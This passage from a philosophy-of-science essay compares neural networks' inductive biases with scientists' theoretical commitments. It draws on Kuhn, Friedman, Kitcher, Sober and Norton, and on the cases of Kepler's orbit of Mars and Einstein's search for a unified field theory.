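*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's stronger claim that such values cannot determine a choice at all. Okasha relies on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Suppose the order of three theories, from best to worst, is A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for simplicity; and C, A, B for scope. Then A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two,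 so a majority vote finds no best theory. The paper's answer to Okasha draws on Kuhn's point that subjective elements also play a part in the choice.

Neural networks avoid this problem because their designers express each value as a number and decide how much of one to trade for another. With weight decay, for example, the designer chooses how much extra training error to accept for a given reduction in the weights. Scientists have no agreed way to make such trade-offs. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another, and chemists could disagree about which success mattered more without breaking any rule.

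Carl Hempel's *Scientific Rationality* contrasts Kuhn with philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap, who tried to state precise general rules for judging which of two hypotheses the evidence makes more credible. A prior over functions, combined with Bayesian updating, is such a rule. So an idealised network is closer to the reasoner Carnap hoped to describe than to Kuhn's scientists.

### Friedman and Kitcher on unification

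Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as ultimate. Before the kinetic theory of gases, people had to accept separately how a gas's volume depends on pressure and temperature, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat they absorb. The theory derives all three from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The orbits of planets and the motion of falling bodies follow from the same laws, so we have fewer phenomena to accept independently.

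Counting laws is difficult because anyone can join four of them with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replies that a law counts as several if it splits into parts that we could have sufficient grounds to accept without having sufficient grounds to accept the whole. We could accept the law of diffusion with no view about planets, so the combined law still counts as four. He admits that he has little to say about what makes grounds independent.

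A memorising network raises a similar problem. It is a single function, but it may store thousands of sums separately, while a network that adds angles computes them all the same way. Friedman's test does not apply exactly, because a network has no grounds for accepting anything. The nearest equivalent would be to check whether one stored answer can change without affecting the others.

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, agrees with the general idea but counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template with instructions for filling it in. For example, in "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", A stands for a version of a gene and P for a trait, and filling them in one way explains sickle-cell anaemia. For Kitcher, the best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible.

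The patterns must also be stringent, meaning hard to satisfy. Otherwise the pattern "P, therefore P" would unify all of science, because it fits every fact. Kitcher doesn't say exactly how to weigh stringency against the numbers of patterns and conclusions, and he accepts that in some possible cases there may be no definite answer.

He also requires that nobody use a pattern of argument selectively. Someone who accepts an argument as explaining the path of Mars, and admits that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, must also accept it as explaining the path of Venus. The transformer trained on orbits would fail this requirement, because its force predictions followed no single law across samples. But the requirement applies to people who give explanations, and the transformer was not trained to give any.

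Both accounts are about understanding rather than accurate prediction. Friedman says that a world with fewer independent phenomena is easier to comprehend, other things being equal. This does not imply that a unified theory is more likely to be true. The aim of understanding can therefore give a scientist a good reason to look for unity, and that reason has no counterpart in a network's training objective.

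### Sober and Norton on background facts

If simplicity is supposed to be evidence of truth, we need to know why. Suppose both lamps in a room go out at the same moment. One power cut is a simpler explanation than two separate bulb failures. If a power cut and the failure of each bulb all have a probability of 1 in 1,000 on any evening, the power cut is a thousand times as probable as two independent failures. Now suppose the bulbs come from a bad batch and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing that evening. Two independent failures then have a probability of 1 in 100, which makes them ten times as probable as the power cut, even though the power cut is still the simpler explanation.

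The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded in 1988 that "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory." On this view, simplicity is evidence for a hypothesis only when facts about the subject make it so. *Simplicity as a Surrogate* (Norton, 2021) defends the same position with the example of bird tracks on a beach. We attribute a single line of alternating left and right prints to one bird, not to two one-legged birds hopping in step. But when tracks criss-cross the whole beach, we infer a flock, although a single bird would be the simpler hypothesis. Our knowledge of birds explains both judgements, while a rule of minimising the number of birds explains only the first.

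Such background assumptions can be wrong. In his rules of reasoning, Isaac Newton wrote that we should assign the same cause to the same effects as far as possible, and one of his examples was the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the Sun. Norton points out that this inference seemed safe because Newton assumed that only burning could produce such intense light, but the Sun shines by nuclear fusion.

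Simple descriptions depend on background facts too, because the choice of language determines which descriptions are short. In one of Norton's examples, the true relation is the straight line y = x, but someone records z = arcsin x instead of x. The true curve is now y = sin z, which no polynomial of finite order can match exactly. Polynomials up to the fourth order fitted the simulated data well where x lay between 0 and 0.9 but failed immediately outside that range. Someone fitting sine waves would have avoided this problem. Learned activation functions gave networks the same kind of advantage on modular addition, where wave-like curves suit the task.

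Scientists' opinions about general relativity changed in a similar way. In 1919, newspapers reported that only twelve people could understand it. By 1973, the standard textbook called it the simplest of all physical theories, provided one states it geometrically.

Norton therefore thinks that the main task is to choose a language that suits the subject. Nineteenth-century astronomers who sighted a comet first tried to fit a parabola, then an ellipse and then a hyperbola, and did not consider a straight line. They knew that comets have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell apart from a parabola near the Sun. Chen takes the opposite approach and treats simplicity itself as basic.

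Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Norton's account does not apply to classical learning theory, whose guarantees against overfitting assume nothing about whether the world is simple. But they also say that a designer has to check a simple class of rules against what people know about the problem, and that this check remains informal. Their view and Norton's seem compatible, because background facts can explain why one small class, such as the conic sections, contains a good rule when most others do not.

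A simple hypothesis can also be useful even if its simplicity is not evidence that it is true. When Edwin Hubble proposed in 1929 that distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, he fitted a straight line to data that he could have fitted with a tenth-order polynomial. The line was easier to work with, and if it had been wrong, new data would have exposed the error sooner. Norton notes that testing simple hypotheses first is good advice even in a world that is no simpler than it has to be.

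### Comparing a bias with a commitment

| Question | A network's bias | A scientist's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be stated? | Designers can state what they built in, but have to measure the rest | The person who holds it can state it, at least on reflection |
| Are there reasons for it? | The designers may have some, but the network needs none | The person who holds it can give reasons, good or bad |
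| What is its scope? | It affects every task the network learns | Its holder can limit it to the subjects it suits |
| What would count against it? | Data can outweigh it, but replacing it takes redesign or further training | Observations, conflict with other theories, or a better argument |
| Who answers for it? | The people who build and use the network | Its holder, in front of other scientists |

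Deliberate theoretical commitments and built-in biases differ in scope. An astronomer can fit parabolas to comets and sine waves to tides, choosing each function for reasons specific to the subject. A ReLU network has the same tendency towards simple functions whether it receives photographs or electricity prices, and someone else has to notice that the tendency suits one better than the other.

A deliberate commitment can also change when the reason for it no longer applies. An astronomer who uses parabolas because comets have elongated orbits can switch to an ellipse after learning that a new object is a planet, without measuring anything first. A network with a bias towards parabolas would need enough measurements to outweigh that bias.

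### Kepler and eight arcminutes

Around 1600, Johannes Kepler began working on the orbit of Mars, using observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Like earlier astronomers, he started with circles. One of his circular theories matched the recorded directions of Mars to about 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), but it put Mars at the wrong distances from the Sun. When he moved the centre of the circle to correct the distances, the predicted directions were wrong by as much as 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

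In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Kepler noted that Ptolemy could have ignored the error in Kepler's own theory of Mars's orbit, because Ptolemy claimed an accuracy of only about 10 arcminutes. Tycho's observations were much more accurate, so Kepler rejected the theory. He then recalculated the Earth's orbit and tried an egg-shaped path for Mars before reaching the ellipse in about 1605. The ellipse is less than half a per cent narrower than it is long.

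A learner whose fixed bias restricted it to a single circle would have returned the best circle and left the error in place. A learner restricted to combinations of circles would have fitted the data by adding another circle, because enough small circles riding on larger ones can reproduce almost any repeating motion, so the observations of Mars would not have counted against its restriction.

A learner with a preference for circles would eventually have changed its answer, much as Kepler did. How soon depends on the errors it expects. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with spread σ, encoding an observation takes on average (d/σ)²/(2 ln 2) more bits when the prediction is wrong by d than when it is correct. For an error of 8 arcminutes, that is about 11.5 bits if σ is 2 arcminutes, roughly Tycho's accuracy, and about 0.46 bits if σ is 10, roughly Ptolemy's. Suppose, as an invented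 figure, that an ellipse takes 50 more bits to describe than a circle. Using observations from the points of the orbit where the circle fits worst, the learner would switch after 5 if it expected Tycho's accuracy, but only after about 110 if it expected Ptolemy's.

Kepler's decision therefore relied on a judgement from outside the data, based on his knowledge of how good Tycho's instruments were. Norton stresses that all ordinary curve fitting assumes a model of how errors enter the measurements. A learner without Kepler's knowledge could estimate the size of the errors from how far the points lie from its best circle, but it might then mistake the 8-arcminute discrepancy for noise.

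He also revised selectively, giving up the circle but keeping the Sun at the centre of his astronomy. He had a physical reason for not adding more circles, because he thought the Sun moves the planets and could not see how a planet would circle an empty point. The learner with a preference for circles might have arrived at the same ellipse, but without that reason for rejecting the extra circle.

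### Einstein's search for a unified field theory

An impressive success supported Albert Einstein's commitment to simplicity. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than the pull of the other planets can explain. Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped discover Neptune from a similar discrepancy in Uranus's orbit, proposed another unseen planet, but nobody found it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2.

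A learner that favours short descriptions would have selected Hall's proposal over general relativity. Writing the new exponent to eight decimal places takes only about 27 extra bits, while general relativity needed new mathematics that would have taken very long to write out in the language of the time. Yet other astronomers examined Hall's law and rejected it, and in 1915 general relativity gave the right figure, 43 arcseconds per century, without adjusting any number to fit.

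Einstein drew a general lesson from his experience. In a 1933 lecture that Norton quotes, he said that nature is the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas and that pure thought can grasp reality, although experience remains the only test of whether a mathematical construction is useful in physics. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he looked for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, which he hoped would also account for quantum phenomena. He never found one that worked, and most physicists came to think his approach was mistaken.

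Over those thirty years, Einstein's preference worked much as a fixed bias would have. It led him to propose one set of equations after another, and he dropped each when it failed. In the terms used for networks, the evidence overrode each candidate theory without replacing the bias. In 1929 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli offered to bet that Einstein would give up his latest version within a year, and Einstein gave it up after about two.

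Einstein's commitment still differed from a built-in bias because he stated it openly. In 1949 he wrote that his belief in laws without arbitrary constants rested on nothing more than faith in the simplicity of nature. Because he admitted this, other physicists could reject the assumption while accepting general relativity, and science did not depend on him changing his mind. Einstein kept his belief, which counts strongly against the idea that people revise a commitment just because they can state it. Kuhn held that lifelong resistance to a new theory violates no scientific standard, so he would not call such persistence a mistake.

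### Three objections to the contrast

Newton's assumption about fire and sunlight shows that scientists often rely on commitments they have never put into words. The best reason to distinguish such tacit assumptions from biases is that they can still become explicit, even if they have guided someone's reasoning for decades and resisted evidence. Once asked whether anything other than burning could produce so much light, the person who made the assumption can consider the question and answer it with reasons.

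That reply works, but it relies heavily on other people. Einstein's critics did most of the revising. Researchers also measure a network's bias and change it, as they did when they replaced ReLU. The fair comparison is therefore between a scientist in a community and a network with its developers. Both groups can revise an assumption for reasons, but the scientist can take part in the revision and an image classifier cannot.

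An architecture can itself reflect a deliberate commitment, but that commitment belongs to its designers. The designers of equivariant networks have a physical reason for building in symmetry, and AlphaFold's developers published their reasons for dropping it. The designers' commitment can also differ from the network's actual bias, as when a convolutional network treats shifted images only approximately alike. In such cases, the designers' statement accurately describes what they intended but not how the network behaves.

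Language models are the hardest case to classify. A model asked to prefer the explanation with the fewest causes can state, apply and defend that principle. The principle it states may not be the one that governs its answers, but the same is true of people. The definition of a commitment doesn't exclude language models, so deciding whether a model has one requires examining how its behaviour depends on reasons.

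An experimenter could test this with Kepler's problem. The model would receive measurements that fit a circle except for small deviations, and an instruction to prefer simple orbits. In some conversations it would also learn that the instruments are accurate to 2 arcminutes, and in others only to 10. Other versions would add an irrelevant detail, such as the user's fondness for ellipses. A model that held the preference for reasons should give up the circle when the instruments are accurate and ignore the user's taste. It should do the same when the problem isn't about planets and when the instruction is worded differently. Passing would be good evidence of a commitment within a conversation. A separate test, without the instruction, would be needed to find out whether the model has the commitment when nobody asks for it.

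### Theory in the data

Philosophers call an observation theory-laden if what people observe, or what they count as data, depends on theories they already hold. Enthusiasts for machine learning have sometimes claimed that it avoids this because it draws its conclusions from the data alone. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argued in 2015 that the claim is partly right. He examined two standard methods, decision trees and a flexible form of curve fitting, and found that theory shapes how researchers frame the question they give to the algorithm, but that the methods do not need a prior hypothesis about the causes at work in the phenomenon. Mel Andrews has since argued more broadly that the ideal of theory-free machine learning is a mistake.

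An engineering example, which Norton uses for another purpose, shows how much theory can enter before learning begins. The Moody chart, published in 1944, summarises many experiments on fluids flowing through pipes. Engineers use it to find the drop in pressure from the fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the pipe's diameter and roughness. Temperature is left out on the assumption that it matters only through its effect on density and viscosity. A network trained on a table with the same columns would inherit this assumption even if nobody had built it into the architecture, and no amount of data in those columns could reveal that it was wrong.

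Pietsch's distinction is useful, but it fits some networks better than others. A network with built-in rotational symmetry contains a hypothesis about the phenomenon. A plain ReLU network also favours some relations between causes and effects over others, but this preference is not anyone's theory about a particular subject. Theory-ladenness therefore does not imply commitment, since a network's predictions can depend on a theory that none of its current users know about.

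### Models that have read only old texts

Language models trained on current text have been trained on explanations of relativity, so their ability to derive it is weak evidence that they could have discovered it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text written up to 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

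This is still a proposal, though suitable models exist on a small scale. In December 2025, a group including researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, each trained only on texts from before a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. The group presented them mainly as a way for historians and social scientists to explore how people of the time wrote and thought. Training a model without later physics makes it possible to test whether the model can make discoveries, but does not show that it can.

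A negative result would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use for leading models today, and a failure might reflect only a lack of general ability. A positive result could come from later text leaking into the training data, since later editions carry new prefaces and footnotes, and scanned books often have the wrong date. The experimenters also know the answer, so a helpful prompt could supply part of it, as when researchers shortened a network's memory and it learned Newtonian forces.

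Two cases from the history of astronomy could make the test more informative. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the right response was to keep Newton's law and look for another planet, but explaining Mercury's deviation required replacing the law. Experimenters could give the Uranus problem to a model with a cutoff of 1840 and the Mercury problem to one with a cutoff of 1911. A model with a fixed tendency to protect the accepted theory would succeed on Uranus and fail on Mercury, and one with a fixed tendency to propose new laws would do the reverse. To succeed on both, a model would have to use the details of each case, such as the many failed searches for a planet near Mercury.
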